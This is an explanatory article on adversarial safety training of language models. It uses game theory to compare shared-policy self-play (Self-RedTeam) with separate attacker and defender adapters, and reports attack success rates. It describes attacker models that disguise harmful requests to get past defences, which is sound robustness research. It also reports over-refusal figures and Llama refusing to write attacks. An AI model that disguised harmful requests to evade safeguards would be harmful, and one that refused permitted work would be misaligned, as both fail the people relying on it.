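# Equilibrium and exploitation when attackers and defenders are trained in fixed roles

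## What fixed roles, shared policies and exploitability mean

Adversarial training aims to make an AI system more robust by training it on inputs that an opponent has designed to make it fail. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to small image classifiers. Developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. The opponent is often a second language model, the attacker, which earns reward when it gets the protected model, the defender, to produce a forbidden response. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and, in most designs, for still doing useful work.

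A developer can train two separate models, one that only attacks and one that only defends, or a single model that plays both roles against copies of itself. Researchers disagree about which approach produces the more robust defender. They also disagree about whether the two sides reach a stable outcome, possibly with one side winning most of the time, or keep cycling through strategies to counter each other. The terms used to describe these disagreements come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people or programs decide.

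### An attacker, a defender and two targets

A game in this sense consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. Take an attacker who can strike one of two targets, A (worth 3) or B (worth 1), and a defender who can guard only one of them. They choose at the same moment. A strike on an unguarded target earns the attacker what the target is worth, and a strike on a guarded target earns nothing. Whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, which makes the game zero-sum, so one table of the attacker's payoffs describes all of it:

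| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against an opponent held fixed. In a game with two targets, A and B, if the defender always guards A, the attacker's best response is to strike B. The defender then does best to switch to B, the attacker responds by striking A, and the defender returns to A, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone, or equivalently, in which each strategy is a best response to the other (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*). In the two-target game, both players must randomise to reach an equilibrium.

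Suppose the defender guards A with probability q. The attacker then earns 3(1 − q) on average by striking A and q by striking B. If one of these were larger, the attacker would always strike that target, and the defender would do better by always guarding it. The two must therefore be equal at equilibrium, which gives q = 3/4. Now suppose the attacker strikes A with probability p. The defender loses 1 − p on average by guarding A, because the strikes on B get through, and 3p by guarding B. These losses are equal at p = 1/4, so the attacker strikes A, the more valuable target, only a quarter of the time.

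The attacker earns an average of 0.75 from either target against this defender, and the defender loses an average of 0.75 to this attacker whichever target it guards. The value of the game is 0.75, which means that the attacker can guarantee at least that much on average and the defender can guarantee losing no more. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) state in *Approximate Exploitability* that in any two-player zero-sum game, the most one side can secure against a worst-case opponent equals the lowest payoff to which the other side can limit it. Such a game has a single value even if it has several equilibria.

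The equilibrium here is stable but favours the attacker. More training cannot reduce the defender's loss below 0.75, because the rules of the game set that limit. The defence looks even worse when judged by the number of successful attacks. The attacker hits an unguarded target in 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8 of rounds, although nine in ten of those hits are on the less valuable target. Work on language models usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. In this game, that rate is 62.5 per cent even when the defender plays perfectly.

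Language models fit the two-target game imperfectly. The defender reads the attacker's message before answering, so the moves are not simultaneous, but the attacker's intent stays hidden. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the contest as a game of imperfect information, in which each side has to infer the other's purpose from the visible text alone.

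The payoffs may not be strictly opposed either. In a general-sum game, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety training is such a game. If the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, so the attacker gets nothing for provoking gibberish.

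Unlike a zero-sum game, a general-sum game need not have a single value. Wellman and colleagues give the textbook example of two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they hear Bach, their payoffs are 3 and 2, and if they hear Stravinsky, their payoffs are 2 and 3. Both outcomes are equilibria, so each person's payoff depends on which equilibrium they reach.

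### Exploitability

Few training runs land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need to measure how far a pair of strategies is from one. The pair's exploitability is the payoff a best-responding attacker would earn against the fixed defender, minus the payoff the fixed attacker would earn against a best-responding defender. At the equilibrium of the two-target game, both payoffs are 0.75, so exploitability is 0.

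If the attacker always strikes A and the defender always guards A, every strike fails. The attacker's best response is to switch to B and earn 1. The defender is already best-responding, which holds the attacker to 0, so the exploitability is 1. Although this defender stops every strike from the only attacker it has faced, it is less safe than the equilibrium defender, which would let some of those strikes through.

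The value of the game, 0.75, divides that total of 1 between the two players. The defender's share is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, the damage that a well-chosen attack could do beyond the unavoidable amount. The attacker's share is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability one player at a time in this way, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's payoff at equilibrium. The one-sided figure is more useful for judging a hardened defender, because a developer has little reason to mind if the training attacker was easy to beat. Neither figure measures total harm, since the equilibrium defender scores zero on both and still loses 0.75 a round.

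Papers define exploitability differently, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the full difference, as above. Timbers and colleagues call that quantity NashConv and use "exploitability" for half of it, so the pair with an exploitability of 1 would score 0.5 on their scale. *ApproxED* (2023) notes that in two-player constant-sum games exploitability reduces to the duality gap of optimisation theory. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. This definition also works in general-sum games, where there is no single value to subtract.

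### Roles, parameters and opponents

The term "self-play" is used for very different training arrangements. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for one policy that plays both sides, with the input rearranged so that the policy always sees the game from the side it is playing. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a player observes into what it does. Paulus and colleagues also use the term for one model in both roles. Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, use it for training one attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied collection of separate defenders that learn at the same time. La Malfa and colleagues call their method "Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play", although its attacker and defender share no trainable parameters.

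Training an attacker and a defender involves three design decisions: whether a learner keeps one role throughout, whether the two roles share parameters, and which opponents each side trains against. Each can change without changing the others. In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, for example, rival teams build the entrants, so their parameters are separate, but each entrant alternates between the first and second seat, so its role is not fixed. The method of La Malfa and colleagues fixes the roles but shares most of the parameters. The attacker and defender are two adapters, small sets of added weights, attached to one frozen base model. In the largest version, the adapters make up about 2 per cent of the model's parameters.

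In shared-policy self-play, one set of parameters plays both attacker and defender, and the prompt or another input specifies the role. The example that later papers on language models most often use for comparison is Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). In Self-RedTeam, one model writes an attack and then responds to it as the defender. A training step that improves the attack also changes the defender, because both roles use the same weights. Separate training gives each side its own trainable parameters, so updating one leaves the other unchanged.

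The choice of opponents is independent of the other two decisions. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains two models in alternation, each against the latest frozen version of the other. Paulus and colleagues update both sides together, and in one variant they generate the training contests from running averages of each model's recent weights, so the opponents slightly reflect earlier versions of themselves. Wallace and colleagues select a defender from their collection for each training episode, so that the attacker does not just learn one model's quirks. A shared policy could also face any of these kinds of opponent, including stored copies of its earlier self. When one arrangement beats another in an experiment, any of the three decisions may be the cause, and many comparisons change more than one at a time.

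### Turning an asymmetric game into a symmetric one

Attack and defence seem poorly suited to a policy that plays itself. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) defines a game as symmetric when all players have the same strategies and the payoffs depend only on the strategies, not on who plays them. The two-target game is not symmetric, because striking and guarding are different acts with different payoffs.

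A coin toss repairs the mismatch. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, describe the construction under the name of role-based symmetrization. Before each round a fair draw decides who attacks and who defends, and a strategy becomes a complete plan that covers both roles. The two-target game then has four plans. Write "A/B" for "strike A when attacking, guard B when defending". The average payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

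| | A/A | A/B | B/A | B/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A/A** | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| **A/B** | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **B/A** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **B/B** | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row and second column, the row player gains 3 when it attacks, because it strikes A while the other player guards B. It loses nothing when it defends, because it guards A while the other player strikes A. The entry is the average, 1.5. Each entry is the negative of the one across the diagonal, so it no longer matters which player is which. One policy that receives its role as part of its input can play both sides. In equilibrium, it uses the old solution for each role, striking A with probability 1/4 when attacking and guarding A with probability 3/4 when defending.

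The value of the new game is 0, as it is for every symmetric zero-sum game, even when one role has the advantage. The policy still gains 0.75 when it attacks and loses 0.75 when it defends, and the coin toss averages the two. A reward curve near zero in shared-policy self-play is therefore no evidence that the defender does as well as the attacker. Only results reported separately for each role would show whether it does.

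Tuyls and colleagues do not use this construction in their analysis. It requires every player to be able to play both roles, and it makes the problem larger. Two strategies per side became four plans, and a hundred per side would become ten thousand. A neural network avoids the worst of this growth because it only has to produce a response for its current role, without listing all the plans.

The construction shows that a sufficiently flexible shared policy can represent the equilibrium, but not that training will find it. McAvoy and Hauert (2015) describe a related difficulty in biology in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*. They found that whether a player's inborn type and strategy can be merged into a single composite strategy, giving a symmetric game, depends on how strategies spread. Merging can work when offspring inherit both type and strategy, but individuals who imitate their neighbours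 copy the strategy and keep their own type, so the merged game can be an inaccurate model of what happens. The parallel with machine learning is loose, but there too, two arrangements with matching equilibria can have different learning dynamics.

### Settling on average and settling in fact

"The training converged" can mean two things. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines last-iterate convergence to mean that the most recent strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Time-average convergence means only that the average of all strategies played so far approaches one.

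The two targets illustrate the difference. Suppose each side chooses one target per round, with the attacker striking A in one round out of four and B in the rest, and the defender guarding A in three rounds out of four and B in the rest. Their average strategies over the run are exactly at equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0. In any single round, the exploitability is 1 if the defender is guarding A and 3 if it is guarding B. Cycling, in which each side keeps returning to earlier strategies as it adapts to the other, can produce this pattern indefinitely.

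Averages behave well for a reason that takes only a few lines. A learner's regret after T rounds is what the best single strategy, picked with hindsight, would have earned, minus what the learner did earn. Add the attacker's regret to the defender's. The payoffs they actually received cancel, because the game is zero-sum, and what remains is T times the exploitability of the time-averaged pair. Hence:

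exploitability of the average = (attacker's regret + defender's regret) / T

If both learners' regret grows more slowly than T, their average strategies therefore approach equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this result to Freund and Schapire in 1999. With standard algorithms, regret grows like √T, so the exploitability of the average strategies shrinks like 1/√T.

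*The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when learners run independently and see only the payoff of the action they took, their last iterate, meaning their current strategies, cannot be guaranteed to approach equilibrium faster than T^(−1/4). To cut the error tenfold, the average needs about a hundred times as many rounds and the last iterate at least ten thousand times as many. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* recovers the 1/√T rate for the last iterate when each learner also observes its opponent's actions. For a large family of games, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general procedure that converts the averages of one learning process into the last iterates of another. All of these theorems are about games with well-behaved payoffs, which are not guaranteed when the players are language models.

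The distinction matters in practice because a developer normally releases the last iterate, the weights at the end of training. To use the average strategy instead, the developer would have to keep the earlier checkpoints and draw one at random for each contest, because averaging the networks' weights does not generally average their behaviour.

### Cross-play and what it leaves open

Since nobody can compute an exact best response to a language model, researchers commonly use cross-play, which pits attackers from one training run or stage against defenders from another. This can reveal a defender that has learned to beat only the attacker it trained with. La Malfa and colleagues ran such a tournament between their models and Self-RedTeam's, using a hundred harmful requests and a language model as judge. At the two smaller model sizes, their attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders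 in 17 and 18 per cent of attempts, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against theirs in 6 per cent. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms* describes a version for whole populations, which plays every member of one against every member of the other and scores the resulting table at its Nash equilibrium.

Results against a strong opponent do not give an upper bound on a player's exploitability. In the two-target game, the equilibrium attacker earns 0.75 against both a defender who always guards A and one who always guards B, although one of these defenders can lose as much as 3 and the other at most 1.

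Poker programs that are nearly even head to head can still be highly exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examined leading programs from the annual competition. Every match between the top three of 2016 was decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Lisý and Bowling then built a simple opponent that had access to each program's strategy and looked one action ahead. It won several big blinds per hand. Each program they tested was therefore more exploitable than a player who immediately folds every hand, which loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that two of those entrants, Act1 and Slumbot, were statistically indistinguishable head to head but differed by 1.3 big blinds per hand in measured exploitability.

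Cross-play does give a lower bound on a defender's exploitability, because the defender's worst case is at least as bad as its result against any attacker tested. A stronger search for attackers makes the test more informative. Timbers and colleagues freeze the agent being tested and train a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning. On two small games where the exact exploitability is known, their neural-network opponents achieved between 86 and 97 per cent of it. Against a poker strategy that always calls, the figure fell to 69 per cent, so when a trained attacker fails to find a larger weakness, the cause may be the attacker's own limitations.

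Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability is a limited measure, because programs of very different strength can get the same score. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats each of them every time. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning line.

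## The case for one policy playing both attacker and defender

When one model plays both attacker and defender, each role gets a harder test as the other improves. Supporters of shared-policy self-play also argue that the two roles depend on much of the same knowledge, so practice in one can help the other. Self-play is also practical because a developer has only one model to train and store. The clearest example of shared knowledge comes from a board game that mathematicians solved before anyone trained a neural network to play it.

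### A game in which both roles need the same judgement

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used an attacker-defender game based on work by the mathematicians Paul Erdős, John Selfridge and Joel Spencer. The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, with pieces scattered across them. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other set each move up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K, and the defender wins by destroying all the pieces before that happens.

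Suppose the defender chose which set to destroy by tossing a coin. A piece at level i would have to survive K − i tosses to reach the top, which has a probability of 2^−(K−i). Adding up these probabilities for all the pieces gives the potential of the position:

potential = Σ nᵢ · 2^−(K−i), where nᵢ is the number of pieces at level i

Spencer proved that the defender can always win if the potential starts below 1, and that the attacker can always win otherwise.

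The defender's winning strategy is to destroy whichever set has the higher potential. The surviving set has at most half of the total potential, and moving up a level doubles that, so the total never grows. A piece at level K has a potential of 1, so no piece can reach that level if the total starts below 1. The attacker's winning strategy is to divide the pieces so that each set has a potential of at least 1/2. The surviving set's potential then doubles to at least 1.

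On a board with K = 3, for example, a piece at level 2 counts for 1/2 and a piece at level 0 for 1/8. One piece at level 2 and four at level 0 add up to 1, and the attacker wins by separating the single piece from the four. If the defender destroys the four, the single piece reaches the top. If the defender destroys the single piece, the four move to level 1, again totaling 1, and the attacker can divide them two and two. With three pieces at level 0 instead of four, the total would be 7/8, and the defender could win.

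Both strategies depend on deciding which of two sets has the higher potential. The defender does this once per turn, while the attacker can do it repeatedly to find an even division. The attacker lines up the pieces by level, cuts the line in the middle, decides which side has the higher potential, and moves the cut into that side, repeating the comparison until the two sides balance. Raghu and colleagues proved that cuts of this kind are enough for the attacker to play optimally. A single network that learns to compare two sets can therefore play both roles, and whatever it learns about the worth of a piece while defending also improves its attacks.

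The researchers first trained defenders against scripted attackers. A defender trained against the optimal attacker did worse against one that divided the pieces unevenly, although in theory the uneven attacker is easier to beat. They then trained an attacker and a defender as separate networks, alternating between the two. This defender did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, which it had never met. But the attacker lost to the defender it was training with on a board with 15 levels and a starting potential of 1.1, where the attacker can always win. An attacker trained only against an optimal defender won under the same settings.

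Raghu and colleagues trained one network in both roles and tested its defence against a scripted attacker. It clearly outperformed defenders that had trained against that same attacker, which is a strong result because the test favoured those defenders. But the researchers did not compare the shared network directly with the separate attacker and defender networks, so the result does not isolate the benefit of sharing parameters. Training against a learning opponent had already helped in the experiments with separate networks.

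The researchers also wrote the attacker's search procedure by hand, after proving that it would work. Language models have no equivalent guarantee. Their attacker and defender roles plausibly overlap, because an attacker has to anticipate what a defender will refuse and a defender has to recognise disguised harmful intent, but the extent of the overlap has to be measured.

### Keeping the opponent at the right level

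A learner gains little from an opponent that it always beats or never beats. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) shows how far training can go when both sides improve together. Its agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps, and the main reward depended only on whether the seekers could see a hider. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps out of reach. By 380 million games, the seekers were riding on boxes to get into the shelters, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

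In the experiments Baker and colleagues reported, all the agents shared one policy. They also tried giving each agent its own parameters, and these agents went through the same six stages of strategy but needed more experience. This is direct evidence that sharing speeds up learning, but not that it improves the final result. Separate parameters also stopped teammates from sharing a policy with each other, so some of the speedup may have come from pooling the experience of several hiders rather than from any overlap between hiding and seeking.

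*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. One model played both sides in noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a negotiation game, with its role given in the prompt. Models trained against fixed opponents learned to exploit those opponents' habits, whereas models trained by self-play kept improving. The average score of one four-billion-parameter model on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. The study aimed to improve reasoning and did not test resistance to attack.

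Playing both roles complicates training because one role often has an advantage, such as moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and judged each result against that average. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

A shared policy does not guarantee an even contest either, since the same model can be much better at one role than the other.

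### How Self-RedTeam trains one model

The fullest test of this approach in language-model safety is Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets*. Each contest starts with a seed prompt, which is a plain request. The developers took 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, a public collection of safety-training prompts.

Half of the seeds go straight to the defender. For the other half, the model first gets the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed. It must make a harmful request harder to recognise without changing its intent, or make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then receives the rewritten prompt with the defender's instructions and replies. In both roles it writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the other role never sees this reasoning.

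A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards. Each role is also rewarded for following the required format, and the attacker is rewarded for keeping its rewrite in the same category as its seed, harmful or harmless.

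The training step then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Each output's score is compared with the average for its role, much as in SPIRAL. If the two roles shared one average, nearly all the outputs of a role that usually lost would be marked as poor, including its better ones. The developers found separate averages particularly important for performance. Each update uses one batch containing both attack and defence outputs.

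Training on game rewards alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The main version of Self-RedTeam therefore mixes in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The original model wrote these answers.

### What the experiments found

The developers trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. They compared self-play with "defender-only" training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for four of the models on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak.

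| Model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play | Defender-only with fine-tuning | Self-play with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 68.1 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 34.5 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 24.0 |

Self-play did better in every pairing, but the size of the gain depends on which columns are compared. The abstract of *Chasing Moving Targets* reports a 65.5 per cent improvement on this test. That figure matches the fall in the last row from 69.5 for defender-only training without fine-tuning to 24.0 for self-play with it. The reduction is 44 per cent when both methods include fine-tuning and 23 per cent when neither does.

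The advantage was also smaller on test sets less closely related to the training prompts. On DAN, a collection of well-known jailbreak prompts, the fine-tuned self-play defenders did slightly worse than the defender-only versions for three of the four models in the table. On the disguised attacks in HarmBench, another standard test, the difference was less than one percentage point for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

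Some of the added robustness came with more refusals of harmless requests. The fine-tuned self-play version of the stripped Llama model answered 80.6 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts written to look dangerous, against 89.4 per cent for defender-only training. For the other three models the gap was two percentage points or less. Without fine-tuning or hidden reasoning, self-play cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to 2.4 per cent, but the model answered only 52.8 per cent of the harmless prompts. With hidden reasoning added, the figures were 14.0 and 85.2 per cent.

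After self-play with fine-tuning, all five models stayed within half a percentage point of their original scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their scores on IFEval, which measures the ability to follow precise instructions, fell by 6 to 15 points. Scores fell by similar amounts after defender-only training with fine-tuning, so self-play does not seem to be the cause.

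The developers trained an "attacker-only" model against a fixed defender. By their measure of differences in meaning, self-play attacks were 21.8 per cent more diverse than this model's. They also used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each model into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of the attacker-only model's attacks, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8 per cent. The attacker-only model mostly repeated a tactic that worked against its one opponent. Compared with the untrained model, self-play raised diversity by only 4.1 per cent on a related measure, which suggests that much of the larger gap reflects variety that the attacker-only model lost.

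### A moving opponent or a shared policy?

These comparisons test whether it helps to train against an opponent that adapts instead of a fixed one. In self-play, the attacks change as the defender improves, while the defender-only model trains on a fixed set of prompts and the attacker-only model trains against a fixed defender. Neither baseline trains separate attacker and defender models together, so the results cannot show whether sharing parameters helped or hurt.

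Even the comparison with static training is imperfect. According to *Chasing Moving Targets*, self-play increased the number of training samples by 50 per cent because the attacker's outputs also count as samples. The fixed set also appears to have contained only plain requests, in which case the defender-only model never practised on disguised ones. Training on a fixed collection of disguised prompts might have narrowed the gap without a learning opponent.

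Separate models can also benefit from training against an opponent that keeps learning. Wallace and colleagues compared joint training of GPT-Red and its defenders with training against frozen attackers, and concluded that joint training was the most scalable way to improve robustness. Comparing Paulus and colleagues' method with Self-RedTeam also doesn't show whether sharing parameters helps, because their method both uses separate parameters and drops the zero-sum reward.

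Self-RedTeam provides some evidence that learning carries over between roles, but the effect is not always the intended one. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack in 25.3 per cent of sampled cases, while the Qwen models refused in about 0.1 per cent or fewer. The developers attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, which affects the attacker through the shared weights. They regard the refusals as a useful safeguard against misuse of the attacker, and the Llama defender still became more robust, although it faced no real attack in about a quarter of those contests.

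The argument from computing resources is easier to verify. The developers chose one model partly because two would double memory use or force them to keep moving parameters in and out of memory. Self-play without fine-tuning took 2 hours 43 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on four high-end processors, against 1 hour 51 minutes for defender-only training, and used no extra processor memory. Using one model saves less memory when compared with La Malfa and colleagues' paired adapters, which share a frozen base model.

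*Chasing Moving Targets* also proves that a defender at equilibrium would reply safely to every prompt, but the proof does not depend on shared parameters. Sharing may even make training harder, since the same weights are trained toward opposing objectives. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this conflict in one model and found that the two roles' updates were slightly but consistently opposed.

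## The case for separate attacker and defender models

When one model plays both attacker and defender, every training step moves the same weights toward two opposed goals. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacker, and that a weak attacker leaves the defender with little to learn from. They propose giving each role its own trainable parameters.

### Two roles, one set of weights

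Call the attack x, the reply y and the defender's reward r, which is positive for a safe reply and negative for a harmful one. The attacker receives −r. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it earned a reward and less likely if it earned a penalty. Write π(x) for the probability that the model produces attack x, and π(y | x) for the probability that it answers that attack with y. The two roles then push the weights in these directions:

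defender's push: g_D = average of r · ∇ log π(y | x)

attacker's push: g_A = average of −r · ∇ log π(x)

Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that most quickly makes an output more likely. A shared model moves in the sum of the two directions:

g_D + g_A = average of r · [∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x)]

If the defender resists the attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model drifts away from prompts it can already handle instead of discovering stronger ones, and they call this drift self-consistency. If the attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The same weights are then trained both to write this prompt and to resist it, and La Malfa and colleagues expect these objectives to conflict and leave the model mediocre in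 both roles.

Neither case is enough to show that sharing weights does harm, because a separate attacker also improves by abandoning attacks that fail and repeating those that succeed. Sharing does harm only if the weight changes that adjust the attacks also damage the defence, or the other way round.

The derivation also skips a step. La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the exact negative of the defender's, with the same weights producing both the attack and the reply. The full gradient of the defender's objective, J_D, must then count both ways in which the weights affect the result:

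∇J_D = average of r · [∇ log π(y | x) + ∇ log π(x)]

The attacker's full gradient is the negative of this, so the two add up to zero and the model would learn nothing. The combined update given earlier results only if each role takes the gradient through its own output and treats the other's output as fixed. Self-play programs work this way because they score each output with the reward of the role that wrote it. The formula therefore describes real training, although it does not follow from the objectives as stated.

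The next step of the argument has the same gap. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that a defender update can also serve the attacker's objective when the two gradients point the same way, but the full gradients can never do so when the objectives are exactly opposed.

The argument can be repaired by asking how much each role improves against an opponent held fixed. For a small step of size η, the shared model's progress is:

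defender's gain against the old attacker = η (|g_D|² + g_A · g_D)

attacker's gain against the old defender = η (|g_A|² + g_A · g_D)

The term g_A · g_D is positive if the two pushes point in similar directions, negative if they oppose each other and zero if they are unrelated. Progress with separate models is the same except that it lacks this term. If both pushes have length 1 and g_A · g_D is −0.6, each role in a shared model makes only 40 per cent of the progress it would make with its own weights. If the term is +0.6, each role makes 160 per cent, which is the benefit that supporters of shared-policy self-play hope for.

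This kind of interference would not show up in the training results. When the new attacker meets the new defender, the defender's average reward changes by η (|g_D|² − |g_A|²), whether or not they share weights, because sharing slows or speeds both sides equally. A developer who watches only the attack success rate during training could see the same curve with shared or separate weights, at least over a small step. To detect the difference, the developer has to test each role against opponents from outside the run.

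### Whether one model can keep the roles apart

La Malfa and colleagues write the attacker's and defender's policies as the same policy, and mention in a footnote that each role also receives its own instructions. Those instructions let one set of weights behave differently in each role. In the two-target game, a shared policy could store a separate probability for each role. Updating one probability would then leave the other unchanged, so g_A · g_D would be zero, and shared-policy self-play would be equivalent to separate training.

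A language model does not divide its weights neatly between attacking and defending, but a large model has more room to do so than a small one, so competition between the roles might fade as models grow. As La Malfa and colleagues say, a contest between attacker and defender requires distinct policies, but using separate parameters is only one way to get them.

*Reflections and Fragments* found slight opposition between the roles in one model, which suggests that training them together causes a small loss at each step. This could add up over hundreds of steps, and the loss per step could be much larger in a small model or at a different stage of training.

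### One frozen model with two adapters

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, the method of La Malfa and colleagues, gives each role its own low-rank adapter. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights. Training leaves this table fixed and changes only the adapter's two thin tables, whose product is added to the original weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

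The attacker and defender each have an adapter that learns only from that role's rewards. The attacker can influence the defender only through the prompts it writes. Most of the rest of the set-up comes from Self-RedTeam, including its code, its instructions to each role, its even mix of harmful and harmless seed prompts, and WildGuard as the judge. La Malfa and colleagues set the defender's learning rate at three times the attacker's. They trained for 100 to 200 steps, and a full run on the largest model took five hours on three high-end processors.

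They compared the adapters with Self-RedTeam's fully trained models at three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table's first four columns of figures give percentage attack success rates on disguised or otherwise adversarial prompts. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model answered in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered |
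|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 |
| 3B, shared | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 |
| 3B, adapters | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 |
| 7B, untrained | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 |
| 7B, shared | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 |
| 7B, adapters | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 |
| 14B, untrained | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 |
| 14B, shared | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 |
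| 14B, adapters | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 |

The adapters do clearly better at 3B, and the two methods are roughly level at 7B. At 14B the shared model does better on three of the four attack tests. It also does better on the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest, where attacks succeed 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the adapters and 1.7 per cent for the untrained model. On StrongREJECT, another set of plain harmful requests, the adapters do better at every size. At 14B they resist 74.8 per cent of these requests, and the shared model resists 70.1 per cent.

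This pattern fits the idea that larger models can keep the two roles separate. It also fits a simpler explanation, that an adapter with about 2 per cent as many parameters as a 14B model cannot change it enough.

On WildJailbreak, La Malfa and colleagues measured attack success rates of 88.5 per cent at 3B and 72.6 per cent at 7B for the shared models, much worse than the 53.9 and 48.9 per cent that Self-RedTeam's developers had reported for the versions with fine-tuning. The two evaluations differ much less on the untrained models, by about eight points at 3B and three at 7B. Differences in prompting or in the saved versions of the models could explain the discrepancy. The adapters would do worse than the shared models on this test at both sizes if the developers' figures were used, although results from two separate evaluations are not strictly comparable.

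The results also depend on the adapter's rank and training length. La Malfa and colleagues tried four combinations of the two at each of the two smaller model sizes, and their main results use a strong one. Self-RedTeam, the shared model, has only one entry at each size. At 3B, a smaller adapter beat the shared model on all four adversarial tests after 100 training steps but did worse on all four after 50.

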